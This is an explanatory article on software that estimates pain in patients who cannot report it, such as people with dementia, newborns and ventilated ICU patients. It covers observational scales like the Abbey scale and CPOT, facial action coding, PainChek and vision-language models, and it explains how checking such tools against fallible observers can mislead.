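# Automated pain assessment for nonverbal patients, and whose interests it serves

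## Judging pain in patients who cannot report it

Automated pain assessment uses software to estimate how much pain a person is in from video of the face, from the voice and movements, or from body signals such as pulse and sweating. Its developers mainly intend it for people with moderate to severe dementia, newborns, and adults in intensive care who are sedated or on a ventilator. Nurses and relatives have long judged pain in these patients by eye, and over the past forty years researchers have written dozens of checklists to help them. Much of the software builds on those checklists, and researchers often test it against them.

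*The story of pain in people with dementia* (Patrascu, Berge and colleagues, 2025) presents a 79-year-old man called Victor as a typical resident of a Norwegian nursing home. A stroke left him with severe dementia, aphasia (the loss of language), paralysis on the right side and nerve pain in his right shoulder. When the shoulder hurts, he cannot tell anyone. He becomes agitated and makes sounds that suggest fear. A nurse who hears him has to work out whether he is in pain, afraid, or agitated from the dementia alone. A wrong guess can leave him without pain relief, or on an antipsychotic drug he does not need.

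### Pain and nociception

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. The 1979 version relied on a person's ability to describe the experience, and critics objected that it did not fit infants or people with dementia, as *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* recounts. The IASP dropped that language and added a note, listed in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, that a human or an animal unable to communicate may still be in pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the definition prescribes a connection between pain and tissue damage and then allows exceptions to it.

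Nociception is the nervous system's encoding of a harmful stimulus. A pinprick excites fine nerve fibres, which pass a signal to the spinal cord. Neurons there can trigger reflexes that pull the hand away and raise blood pressure without help from the brain, but pain requires a working brain. Nociception and pain usually occur together, but UCSF gives an example of each without the other. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, the heart rate may jump although the patient feels nothing. After some strokes, a patient feels pain without nociception, and Victor's shoulder may be such a case. A device that reads pulse and sweating therefore measures, at best, something that often accompanies pain.

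Because pain is the patient's own experience, clinicians treat self-report, the patient's statement in words, numbers or gestures, as the standard. They usually ask for a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable). Patrascu and colleagues point out that even younger adults find it hard to put a number on chronic pain. Still, nobody has a better measure for correcting self-report. For patients with little speech or understanding, *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* sets out a recommended sequence: try for a self-report, look for likely causes of pain, watch the patient's behaviour, ask people who know the patient, and then give a trial dose of pain relief.

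### Who cannot report, and how much pain they have

People with dementia gradually lose the words to report pain, the memory of earlier pain, and the ability to tell whether a treatment helped. Their capacity to feel pain seems to last longer. In *Pain in Alzheimer's Disease*, Stanciu, Costachescu and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments with heat and pressure and found that people with the disease detect pain at roughly normal thresholds. They respond more slowly and report less pain, but their faces and postures still show it. The review attributes this to the disease disconnecting the brain networks that link sensation to emotion and expression. It remains unclear how much the experience of pain itself changes, but clinicians cannot assume that a quiet patient is comfortable.

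Stanciu and colleagues report that 45–75% of people with Alzheimer's disease have pain, rising to 80% in institutions. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites a review of 25 nursing-home studies whose results ranged from 10% to 80%. Differences in how pain was measured probably explain as much of that range as differences among the residents. The same paper cites evidence that dementia is the diagnosis most often associated with lower prescribing of painkillers in long-term care. It also cites evidence that an Australian dementia service identified pain in 65.6% of the people referred to it for disturbed behaviour.

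Overtreatment is a problem as well as undertreatment, so a pain score that is too high can also do harm. About 65% of nursing-home residents regularly take some painkiller, according to Patrascu and colleagues, often without a proper pain assessment before or after. They also cite a placebo-controlled trial of the opioid buprenorphine that found no benefit for pain and considerable side effects in patients who also took antidepressants.

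Newborns cannot say when they are in pain, and those in intensive care undergo many medically justified painful procedures, most often a heel prick for blood. van Rysewyk, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability and Pediatric Pain*, cite a review of studies from 1995 to 2014 in which babies underwent an average of 7.5 to 17.3 painful procedures a day. In that review, and in a newer one covering 5,587 babies, staff gave no pain treatment for most procedures. The counts are probably too low, because few records include failed attempts. For extremely preterm babies, *Comparative Effects of Dextrose and Breast Milk on Physiological Parameters* cites an average of 11.24 procedures a day, with only 12.2% receiving pain relief. In *Current practices in neonatal pain management*, an Italian survey of 153 newborn units, 88.9% of directors reported following guidelines on pain control, but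 only a minority (16.3% to 41.8%) reported using a pain scale.

In intensive care, a breathing tube often makes speech impossible. Sedatives, delirium (acute confusion) or muscle-blocking drugs can also prevent gestures. In *Acute Pain During Intensive Care*, Wlodarczyk‐Abou Elseoud, Kalliomäki and colleagues (2026) followed 711 patients in two Finnish hospitals between 2018 and 2020. At some point in their stay, 76.4% had at least moderate pain while at rest. On an average day 43.7% did, and this share did not decline over the stay, although staff gave opioids freely. Patients under continuous sedation had lower odds of pain, perhaps because sedation eased it. But Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues (2026) caution in *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* that heavy sedation can also mask the behaviour observers look for.

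The Finnish team had to use three different scales because the same patient may be able to give a number in the morning and be too sedated or confused to do so by night. Being nonverbal is often temporary, and sometimes it only means that nobody has found a way for the patient to communicate. Waydhas, Ull and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable in awake non-verbal intensive care*, studied 75 ventilated patients who were awake but could not make themselves understood by gesture, writing or picture boards. Using an eye-operated screen, the patients rated their pain at 3.95 out of 10 on average. An experienced surgeon, scoring their behaviour on a scale that starts at 3 for "no pain", gave them an average of 3.25. The surgeon's scores were unrelated to the patients' own, whereas the patients' answers on two different self-report scales agreed well. The study measured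 pain only at rest and in one hospital, and most of the patients had spinal cord injuries, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere or during painful procedures. The results are still a strong reason to look for a way to ask patients about their pain before turning to an observer.

### How an observational scale works

An observational pain scale is a list of signs with points attached. The Abbey Pain Scale, which Australian researchers developed for people with dementia, has six items. The observer scores each from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe), preferably while someone is moving the patient, since many patients show pain only then. Suppose a carer scores Victor just after washing and turning him:

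| Item | What the carer notes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocalisation | Groans repeatedly | 2 |
| Facial expression | Grimaces, looks frightened | 2 |
| Change in body language | Guards his right arm | 2 |
| Behavioural change | Refused breakfast, unusually for him | 1 |
| Physiological change | Slightly flushed | 1 |
| Physical changes | Stiffened joint in the paralysed arm | 1 |
| **Total** | | **9** |

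On the version of the scale in *The Abbey Pain Scale chart* (Abbey, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), a total of 0–2 means no pain, 3–7 mild, 8–13 moderate and 14 or more severe. Victor has moderate pain. The carer treats it and scores him again an hour later, then every hour until the total falls into the mild band.

The 9 depends a good deal on the carer's judgment. If the carer had thought the groaning and grimace were mild, Victor would have scored 7 and dropped a category. The last item counts conditions likely to hurt, such as arthritis or pressure sores, so a resident can score points on it without showing any pain. The scale also cannot distinguish pain from distress. Jenny Abbey acknowledges this in her instructions, *The Abbey Pain Scale* (2007), and therefore calls it essential to measure whether pain relief works. If Victor calms down after a painkiller, pain becomes the more likely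 explanation, though he may also have calmed down because the washing was over.

Other scales follow the same plan. PAINAD, also for dementia, has five items and a maximum score of 10. The best known scale in intensive care is the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT). Its four items are facial expression, body movements, muscle tension, and either how well the patient breathes with the ventilator or, for patients without a breathing tube, the sounds they make. Each item scores 0 to 2, and a total of 3 or more counts as pain. The surgeon in the eye-tracking study used the Behavioral Pain Scale, which has three items. There are many scales for newborns. *Current pain management practices for preterm infants with necrotizing enterocolitis*, a European survey of units treating babies with this severe bowel disease, found that COMFORTneo was the most common, followed by EDIN, NIPS, N-PASS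 and PIPP.

*Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* (Smith and Harvey, 2022) found only limited evidence for two popular scales, the Abbey scale and PAINAD, and better evidence for several less familiar tools. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, 2025) reports that nurses and carers do not always use pain scales, and that when they do, their ratings may not correspond to any particular behaviour.

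### How researchers grade a pain scale

Sensitivity is the share of patients in pain whom a tool flags. *Evaluating pain in non-verbal critical care patients* cites a comparison in which the CPOT had a sensitivity of 76.5% and the Behavioral Pain Scale 62.7%. At those rates, the CPOT would flag 765 of 1,000 ventilated patients in pain, and the Behavioral Pain Scale would flag 627. Specificity is the share of patients without pain whom the tool leaves unflagged. If a hospital counted a CPOT score of 2 as pain, sensitivity would rise but specificity would fall, because the hospital would catch more patients in pain and also flag more who had none.

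Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in step), and is negative when one set rises as the other falls. Scores can correlate perfectly without being equal, as they would if a tool always gave twice the correct score.

For categories such as "none" and "mild", researchers count how often two raters agree, and here chance can flatter them. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, had pairs of raters assess resting patients with PainChek, a smartphone app that combines automated facial analysis with a carer's checklist. The raters chose the same category 78.3% of the time. But about 86% of all their ratings were "none", and two people who each handed out "none" that often at random would agree on roughly 75% of patients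 anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, kappa is about 0.04 divided by 0.25. The published value was 0.15, which the usual bands classify as slight agreement at best. Sampson and colleagues warn that kappa can mislead when nearly everyone falls into one category. Gwet's coefficient, an alternative designed for that situation, was 0.764 on the same ratings. A reader who sees only one of the three numbers could form a very different opinion of the tool depending on which one it is.

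Criterion validity is the degree to which a tool's scores match a reference standard, the measurement that researchers treat as correct. The reference is self-report if the patient can give it. Otherwise, researchers generally use another observational scale, and so treat that scale's mistakes as correct.

### When the observers were wrong together

None of these statistics can reveal an error that all the observers share. Doctors made a very large error of this kind when, for decades, surgeons operated on newborns with little or no pain relief. According to *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, as late as the 1980s, 77% of newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received a muscle relaxant, either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants paralyse patients without relieving pain, so the babies could not make the movements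 that might have shown they were in pain.

That paper attributes the practice to a belief that newborns could not feel pain, but the review *Fetal Pain* adds that many clinicians cited the dangers of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive. The profession changed partly because of a small trial. Kanwaljeet Anand, an anaesthesiologist, and colleagues compared 16 preterm babies who had the heart-vessel operation under nitrous oxide, with or without the opioid fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had raised stress hormones for up to 24 hours, needed more help from the ventilator and suffered more complications. Parents also played a part. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, credits Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffery had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and died five months later, with bringing the practice to public notice. Even then, clinicians were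 slow to change, as *New techniques, new challenges* acknowledges.

Strictly, Anand's hormone measurements were evidence only of nociception, since no baby could confirm that it had hurt. Much of the reason people found the work persuasive was that babies given fentanyl had better outcomes. Two doctors in the 1970s rating newborn pain on a form might well have agreed almost perfectly, even if both were wrong.

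### Who has a stake in the score

Patients like Victor need relief without needless drugs, and they depend on others to score their pain correctly. *Assessing Pain Research* observes that when someone else rates a patient's pain, the patient may have no way to agree, object or contest the care that follows. Relatives can sometimes speak up for the patient. *The Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for Families (CPOT-Fam)*, a version of the CPOT for relatives, is based on studies in which family members' ratings were close to the patients' own.

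Care staff have to find time to take the pain score and are accountable for how they act on it. Their employer, the provider, is a care home or hospital that has to treat pain with the staff it can get. Patrascu and colleagues put Europe's shortage of caregivers at 7 million and cite an estimate that it will triple by 2050. The shortage also creates demand for the vendor's product. Patrascu and colleagues warn that industry has its own interests, and they want developers to be responsible for validating their products, protecting privacy and preventing misuse. Payers, whether public funds or private insurers, decide whether the tool is worth its cost. Regulators decide whether the vendor may sell it, and for which patients.

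## How software turns a face into a pain score

A carer who scores Victor on the Abbey Pain Scale looks at his face and decides whether the grimace is mild, moderate or severe. Most facial pain software instead measures separate muscle movements, using a coding system that psychologists wrote for human observers decades before computers could apply it.

### Coding a face by hand

Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978. It describes any expression as a set of numbered movements called action units (AUs), each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Lowering the brow is AU4, for example, and wrinkling the nose is AU9. A trained observer grades the strength of most units from A (a trace) to E (as strong as possible). Researchers convert the grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and use 0 for a movement that did not occur. FACS records only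 movement, so a lowered brow is coded as AU4 whether the person is in pain, angry or facing bright sunlight.

*Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) describes a review of 37 studies that looked for the facial movements that distinguish pain. Four kinds were reliable signs: lowering the brow (AU4), tightening the muscles around the eyes (AU6 or AU7), wrinkling the nose or raising the upper lip (AU9 or AU10), and opening the mouth (AU25, AU26 or AU27). Closing the eyes (AU43) was also a reliable sign in patients, but not consistently in laboratory experiments. The same movements indicated pain in people with and without cognitive impairment, which is the main reason to expect the method could work in dementia.

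Learning FACS takes about 100 hours, and coding takes roughly 100 times as long as the recording. A ten-second clip of Victor would take an expert about 17 minutes. No care home can code faces this way, so researchers have tried since the late 1990s to automate the coding.

### From action units to one number

The best-known way to turn the codes into a score is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity (PSPI):

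PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Each "max" term takes the stronger of two neighbouring movements, so the formula does not count a tightened eye region or a raised lip twice. Eye closure is either 0 or 1 and the other three terms go up to 5, so the highest possible score is 16.

Suppose one frame of video shows Victor with his brow lowered (AU4 = 3), cheeks slightly raised (AU6 = 2), eyelids tight (AU7 = 4), a trace of nose wrinkling (AU9 = 1), no raising of the upper lip (AU10 = 0) and eyes closed (AU43 = 1). His score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9.

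In one study that Prkachin and Hammal describe, researchers trained software to sort frames into "none" (0), "trace" (1), "weak" (2) and "strong" (3 or more). Victor's 9 out of 16 would be far into "strong", so it doesn't mean middling pain. PSPI measures how much a face shows, and its formula doesn't tie a 9 to a particular answer on a patient's own 0 to 10 scale.

### From camera to category

A system that Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, tested in an Iranian recovery room shows what an automated version involves. It runs on an ordinary webcam and works as follows:

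1. A detector finds the face in each frame and crops the picture around it. The software steadies the crop, because a jittering crop would look like facial movement.
2. A program called FaceMesh places a dense net of points, known as landmarks, on the brows, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw.
3. From distances and ratios between the landmarks, the software estimates the strength of six action units. It averages each over 15 frames, or half a second, and compares it with the patient's resting face, which it recorded during the first five seconds.
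4. It adds the units up with weights: 0.25 each for lowering the brow and tightening the eyelids, 0.20 for raising the cheeks, 0.15 for wrinkling the nose, 0.10 for raising the upper lip and 0.05 for pulling the corners of the lips. It then rescales the sum to between 0 and 1, using the patient's own recent lowest and highest values.
5. A second program, DeepFace, classifies the patient's emotion, and the system multiplies the score by a matching factor, from 0.7 for "happy" to 1.3 for "angry".
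6. Scores below 0.2 become zero. The system converts the rest to a 0 to 10 scale, smooths the result again, and assigns one of four categories from "no pain" to "severe".

People chose each of these numbers, and their choices affect the score. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.65 if DeepFace classifies the face as angry and 0.35 if it classifies it as happy, or roughly 6.5 versus 3.5 on the final scale. DeepFace's emotion labels were right only 56% of the time. The resting face is also a problem. Patients reported the most pain, 6.12 out of 10 on average, one minute after they arrived, so many were probably in pain while the software recorded what it would treat as their normal expression. A patient who grimaces throughout those five seconds could get a score that is too low for the rest of the session.

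Tarkhan and colleagues compared the system's scores with the self-reports of 50 patients, five times each over half an hour. The correlation was 0.74, some of which probably arose because both measures fell steadily over that time. The system classified only 44% of severe pain as severe, although there were few such cases. All 50 patients were fully alert, none was older than 66, and the researchers excluded anyone with facial paralysis. They hope the system will help patients who cannot speak, but have not yet tested it on any.

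*Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia project that also converts video into "numeric muscle activations". The researchers now want to test it in clinics.

### What PainChek adds up

The PainChek app, which care homes use mainly for residents with dementia, relies less on the camera. A carer films the resident's face for about three seconds, and the software marks nine action units as present or absent. The carer then answers 33 yes/no questions about the resident's voice (9 items), movement (7), behaviour (7), activity (4) and body (6). Each action unit present and each "yes" scores one point, for a maximum of 42.

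Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022), in *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, published counts of the facial signs in 22,194 routine assessments of 3,144 Australians with dementia. The averages in this table follow from those counts:

| Category | Total score | Assessments | Average facial signs | Checklist points needed if all nine facial signs are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 0–6 | 16,617 | 0.9 | 0 |
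| Mild | 7–11 | 3,865 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Moderate | 12–15 | 1,132 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Severe | 16–42 | 580 | 3.1 | 7 |

If the carer ticks nothing, the app rates a resident with six facial signs as having "no pain" and one with all nine as having "mild" pain. A "moderate" or "severe" rating requires ticks from the carer, and those alone can reach 33, well into "severe", even when the resident's face is blank. In practice, severe results included about three facial signs on average, so the carer supplied around 13 points or more. The camera can still change a borderline result, since adding two facial signs to ten ticks raises the rating from "mild" to "moderate".

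The app also ignores how strong a movement is. The frame that gave Victor a PSPI of 9 contains five of PainChek's facial signs (AU4, AU6, AU7, AU9 and AU43) and would score 5 points, or 4 if the software missed the trace of nose wrinkling. Either score, on its own, counts as "no pain". In *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (2018), the developers Atee, Hoti and Hughes argue that carers find it hard to tell mild from moderate or severe behaviour, and that yes/no items leave less room for error. That is a sensible reason to use yes/no items in the carer's checklist, but a less convincing one for discarding the strength of facial movements, which software could measure.

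Yes/no items leave a lot to the carer's judgment. Suppose the app finds three facial signs just after Victor's wash, and the carer ticks groaning, guarding a body part, distressed, flushed, altered routines (he refused breakfast) and a painful medical condition. Victor scores 9, which is mild pain. But PainChek tells carers in its help text that groaning and moaning often occur together and that they should consider both. If the carer also ticks moaning, fear of touch and "confused", Victor scores 12, which is moderate pain. All three extra ticks would be defensible, and a man with severe dementia may well count as confused every day.

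Eight of the items are based on the resident's history rather than their state during the assessment. Six cover signs from the past week, such as changed sleep or resisting care, one covers injuries in the past 7 to 14 days, and one comes from the resident's medical history. A resident with all eight would score in the "mild" band even when comfortable. A painkiller that worked within the hour could not remove any of these points, which makes the score less useful for checking whether treatment helped.

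### In what sense the score is objective

Atee and colleagues wrote in 2018 that dementia care needed a "more objective" assessment system. "Objective" can mean that the result does not depend on who does the assessing. The facial part of PainChek partly achieves this, because given the same video, the software should mark the same nine signs whoever is holding the phone. But the carer decides when to film, can score the face by eye instead, and fills in everything else.

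The 2022 data suggest that scores may depend partly on who does the assessment. After statistical adjustment, average scores ranged from 9.9 for nurses to 12.5 for dementia consultants. Across care homes and services, they ranged from 7.2 to 19.5, though the highest figure was very uncertain. Some of this variation must come from the patients, since homes differ in whom they admit and consultants tend to see more difficult cases. The study could not separate the effect of these patient differences from the effect of how people fill in the checklist.

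"Objective" can also mean that a score reflects the patient's actual pain, and automation adds less to this kind of objectivity than it may seem to. The developers set PainChek's cut-offs by comparing its scores with Abbey categories for the same patients and choosing the boundaries that matched best. A "moderate" PainChek score therefore means, roughly, that a human observer would have chosen "moderate" on the Abbey scale. The two tools agreed closely in the developers' own studies, but PainChek can agree with the Abbey scale and still share its errors.

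Like the Abbey scale, the checklist has difficulty telling pain from distress. In *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 care-home residents. When a carer had ticked "distressed", the odds of a moderate or severe pain score were 12 times as high, the strongest link among the 11 items they studied. They interpret this as evidence that pain drives distress and adds to carers' burden, but acknowledge that "distressed" is itself one of the items in the pain score, which inflates the association. A frightened resident who is not in pain could easily collect ticks for distress, restlessness, crying and resisting care.

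### Who is in the training videos

Software that estimates action units or pain has to learn from examples, and much of it has learned from the same few people. The most popular source is the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, a Canadian collection of 200 videos of 25 people with shoulder pain. Researchers filmed them moving each shoulder in turn, and experts coded the action units in each frame. According to Prkachin and Hammal, about 41% of the published work on automated facial pain assessment up to 2019 used this archive. They also cite evidence that software for detecting action units improves as it learns from more people, up to about 60.

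Most frames in such collections show no pain. In an early test on the archive, software flagged 82% of the frames that experts had coded as pain and 30% of the rest. At that rate, it would raise many false alarms for a nursing home resident who is comfortable most of the day.

BioVid, another widely used collection, has 87 people. The researchers applied heat at four painful intensities and filmed the responses in 5.5-second clips, along with clips without painful heat. Each condition occurred 20 times per person, in random order. Here the correct answer is the strength of the heat, whatever the face does, and the task is much harder. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* cites a 2022 model that could tell the strongest heat from no painful heat 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which was then among the best results. Some of the errors probably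 come from flaws in the software, but others may be unavoidable because not everyone grimaces.

The difference between the two collections affects what results on them mean. A model that does well on expert-coded frames has learned to code faces as an expert would, but it may be no better than the expert at identifying who is in pain.

Software can also perform much worse outside the laboratory. Tarkhan and colleagues cite a model, EDi Pain, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.63 on the shoulder archive but only 0.22 among 931 emergency patients. They suggest their own system does better because it calibrates to each patient's face. That may be part of the explanation, but their 50 patients were recovering from surgery, at a fixed distance from the camera and under steady light, conditions that a busy emergency department doesn't offer.

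### Models that learn directly from video

Newer models often don't use action units. The designer gives the model cropped video and the correct answers, and it learns whatever patterns in the pixels best predict those answers. *ReFace* (2026) traces this shift from hand-designed action-unit features to transformers, the neural network design also used in chatbots. *PainFormer* (2025) took this approach to the largest scale, first training a model on 10.9 million samples for tasks such as recognising faces and emotions, for which data are plentiful, and then using it for pain.

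There is a good case for this approach, because action units omit much of what a face and head do. *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception* cites a study of patients after surgery in which head posture and the positions of facial landmarks predicted severe pain better than action units did. A model that learns from pixels can use such cues without anyone naming them first.

The gains so far are modest. *A Unified Tokenization Framework for Pain Recognition using Heterogeneous 3D Modalities* (Gkikas, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 65 healthy volunteers who received electrical stimulation to the arm and hand. The model had to distinguish between no pain, stimulation that was just painful, and the most the volunteer could stand. From video alone it was right 57% of the time, compared with 40.1% for an older method using hand-designed features and 33% for guessing.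 Adding a measure of blood flow in the brain raised this only to 57.33%. The final test included only 12 volunteers, so small differences between the competing models could easily be due to chance.

Models that learn their own features are also harder to check. If an action-unit system reports that Victor's brow is lowered, a nurse can look at his brow, but learned features offer no such simple check. The PainFormer paper includes maps of the regions that most influenced the model's output, but it still calls for better methods of interpretation before such models enter clinics. A map can show that the model relied on the area around the eyes, for instance, but not whether it responded to pain, fatigue or fear.

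Some researchers have trained models to predict the patient's self-report instead of an expert's coding. This is closer to what clinicians want, but people differ in how much their faces show. Prkachin and Hammal describe one attempt to account for this, which gave each person an expressiveness score based on comparing an observer's rating of the person's pain with the person's own rating. The score required earlier self-reports from the same person, so it could not work for someone like Victor unless he had recorded them before his stroke. A later model used age, gender and complexion instead. These are available for any patient, but they reflect what is typical of a group, so the model can be badly wrong about an individual.

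### Asking a general-purpose model

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, need no special training to produce a pain score. A clinician can give one a photograph and the instructions for an observational scale and ask it to fill in the scale and explain its reasoning. *AI-Driven vision large language framework for pediatric pain assessment* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to surveillance video of 104 children having blood taken, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Chinese open model, Qwen2-VL. The models used the FLACC scale, which gives up to 2 points each for face, legs, activity, crying and how easily an adult can console the child.

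GPT-4o matched the consensus of five pain experts on 86.36% of 286 images, about as often as individual senior experts did. But the experts saw no pain in 68.53% of the images, so a program that always answered "no pain" would have matched them that often. People also picked out clear images from the footage and, because the recordings were too noisy for the software to judge crying, gave the crying score to both the model and the experts. OpenAI has since phased out the version of GPT-4o in the study, and Li and colleagues decided against testing sound with newer models because the results would not have been comparable. If a hospital relied on such a service, its pain scoring could change whenever the vendor updated the model.

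In borderline cases, individual experts sometimes gave a point where the consensus was zero. Li and colleagues attribute this to "subconscious empathy" with a child facing a needle, and consider it an advantage that the model filtered it out. An expert who gives an extra point may be biased, but may also have noticed something the others missed, so the filtering is an improvement only if those children were not in pain. The study had no self-reports to check this, although 16% of the children were over six and many of those could probably have been asked.

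General-purpose models may also rely on crude cues. *Reading Smiles* (2025) tested such models on recognising emotions and found that their performance changed when teeth were visible. GPT-4o, the best of them, relied heavily on eyebrow position. People lower their eyebrows when they are in pain, but also when they are angry or sad.

### What goes wrong between the face and the score

Early errors carry through to the final score. If the face turns away or a shadow falls across the brow, the landmarks shift, and the software may mistake the shift for a facial movement. Tarkhan and colleagues kept the webcam 0.75 to 1 metre from the patient under steady overhead light, and still lost three patients' data to recording failures. When the children in Li's study buried their faces in a parent's chest, the models sometimes scored moderate pain as mild. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o once scored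 a nearby child instead of the patient. Breathing tubes hide the mouth, and sedation can weaken every expression. Landmark software tends to be less accurate on the faces of older people with dementia.

A face can move for reasons other than pain, even when the camera has a perfect view of it. Atee and colleagues list joy as AU6 with AU12, and sadness as AU1, AU4 and AU15. AU6 and AU4 both count towards PSPI, so a broad smile that raises the cheeks to strength 3 has a PSPI of 3, the same as "strong" pain in the four-level scheme. PainChek counts AU12, the main movement of a smile, as a sign of pain, although Prkachin and Hammal think it probably reflects a different process even when it accompanies pain. A resident asleep with an open mouth would get two points, for closed eyes and parted lips. PainChek's high threshold for "mild" prevents such errors from causing an alarm on their own, but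 they could push the score over the threshold for a resident who already has several ticks.

Fear is harder to exclude because it often comes with pain. Some of the children kicked before the needle went in. GPT-4o gave points for leg movement in 72 images where the experts had given none, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling fear from pain. Software can do better in favourable conditions. Prkachin and Hammal describe an experiment in which a model distinguished between pain, six emotions and a neutral face with 84.5% accuracy. But the people in that experiment were acting the emotions, and acted fear is probably much easier to recognise than the fear of a confused man being undressed by a stranger.

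The opposite error, missing pain that is present, is at least as serious. Prkachin and Hammal note that a substantial share of people in pain show no visible sign of it, and that facial signs of pain tend to appear late. They conclude that clinicians should take a pain expression very seriously but should not treat its absence as evidence of comfort. Software that labels a still face "no pain" encourages staff to assume the patient is comfortable.

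## What a pain score is checked against

When software labels a nonverbal patient's still face "no pain", no one can check that label against a definitive answer. Developers can check tumour-detection software against biopsies. The equivalent check for pain is to ask the patient, but the patients who most need the software cannot answer.

Nonverbal patients can't say how much pain they are in, so researchers have to check the software's score against something else. Most often they use an observer's score on a scale such as the Abbey Pain Scale. They can also record patients during a painful procedure, test the software on similar patients who can speak, or give pain relief and see whether the score falls.

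### When an observer is the standard

Suppose a study includes 1,000 patients who cannot report pain, and 500 of them are in pain. A nurse scores them all with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. She flags 300 of the 500 patients in pain, misses the other 200, and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 who are comfortable. The researchers don't know any of this and have only her labels, 350 patients "in pain" and 650 "not in pain", which they treat as correct.

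If a nurse misses 200 of 500 patients in pain, a device that copies her every rating will miss the same 200. Researchers who check the device against her ratings would still report perfect sensitivity and specificity.

Now take a device with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, which is right more often than the nurse (800 patients out of 1,000, against her 750). Its errors are independent of hers, so it flags 80% of the patients in pain whether or not she noticed them:

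| Patients | Number | Device flags | Device does not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pain, nurse flagged | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Comfortable, nurse flagged | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| In pain, nurse missed | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Comfortable, nurse did not flag | 450 | 90 | 360 |

The device flags 250 of the 350 patients whom the nurse flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be about 71%. The nurse did not flag the other 650 patients, and the device leaves 400 of them unflagged, so its specificity appears to be about 62%. The researchers would count 250 false alarms, but 160 of those are patients in pain whom the nurse missed. By these measures the device looks much worse than the copy, but it finds 100 more patients in pain while disturbing 50 more who are comfortable.

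In this study, even a perfect device would appear to have only 86% sensitivity and 69% specificity. These apparent figures depend on how common pain is. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients were in pain, the same nurse would flag 60 of them along with 90 comfortable patients, and the perfect device's sensitivity would appear to be 40%.

An imperfect standard can therefore give a higher score to software that copies the observer than to software that detects pain. The problem is worse when developers also train the software on observers' scores, because training then pushes it to repeat the observers' mistakes. Statisticians could correct the results if they knew the nurse's true error rates, but they would need to know who was in pain to measure those rates.

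The assumption of independent errors probably understates how closely the second device would agree with the observer. Software that reads faces and a nurse who reads faces will probably both miss the patient who doesn't grimace, and errors they share raise their agreement without helping that patient. Agreement with a reasonably good observer still has some value, since a device that guessed at random would not achieve it. It may also be enough for a care home that only wants the same scores with less work.

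### Items that appear in both scores

A pain assessment tool agrees more easily with the standard it is checked against when both count the same signs, as PainChek and the Abbey scale largely do. But they can agree even when both are wrong. Both scores rise if a patient grimaces because a lamp is shining in his eyes, and both stay low if he is in pain but lies still and silent.

Shared items alone can make the totals of two checklists correlate. If two six-item checklists have four items in common, and all the items vary equally, are unrelated to one another and have nothing to do with pain, the totals will still have a correlation of 4/6, or 0.67. Many readers would take that as fair evidence that both checklists measure pain. Real items are related to pain and to one another, so nobody can simply subtract 0.67 from a published correlation, but shared items will still account for some of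 the published agreement.

The overlap grows if one carer fills in both forms after the same wash, because her overall impression of the resident influences both. Researchers can reduce it by having different people complete the two assessments without seeing each other's results. They can also compare parts that do not overlap, such as the camera's facial score and the observer's ratings of voice and movement. That correlation would be lower but more informative.

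The case for buying such software is in tension with the evidence for it. NHS England objects that paper scales rely on the assessor's judgement and that care homes underuse them. OODA Loop's *AI is changing how we quantify pain*, which excerpts a feature in MIT Technology Review, quotes a former nurse named Baird, then director of quality at a care home that used the Abbey scale. Baird called the scoring "a tick‑box exercise" and described agitated residents who received sedatives while their pain went untreated. If carers scored residents that carelessly, the home had good reason to look for something better. But PainChek's cut-offs come from the Abbey scale, and close agreement with careless scores would not show that the app measures pain well. A validation study can use trained raters who take more care, but it then tests the app against a standard that most homes do not meet.

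### How far observers are from patients

Researchers can measure an observer's errors only where the patient can also give a rating. *Professionals underestimate patients' pain*, a review of 80 studies with 20,496 patients, compared staff ratings with patients' own and counted a gap only if it was at least 10% of the maximum score. Ten of the eleven strongest studies found that staff underestimated pain, and the gap tended to widen as pain became more severe.

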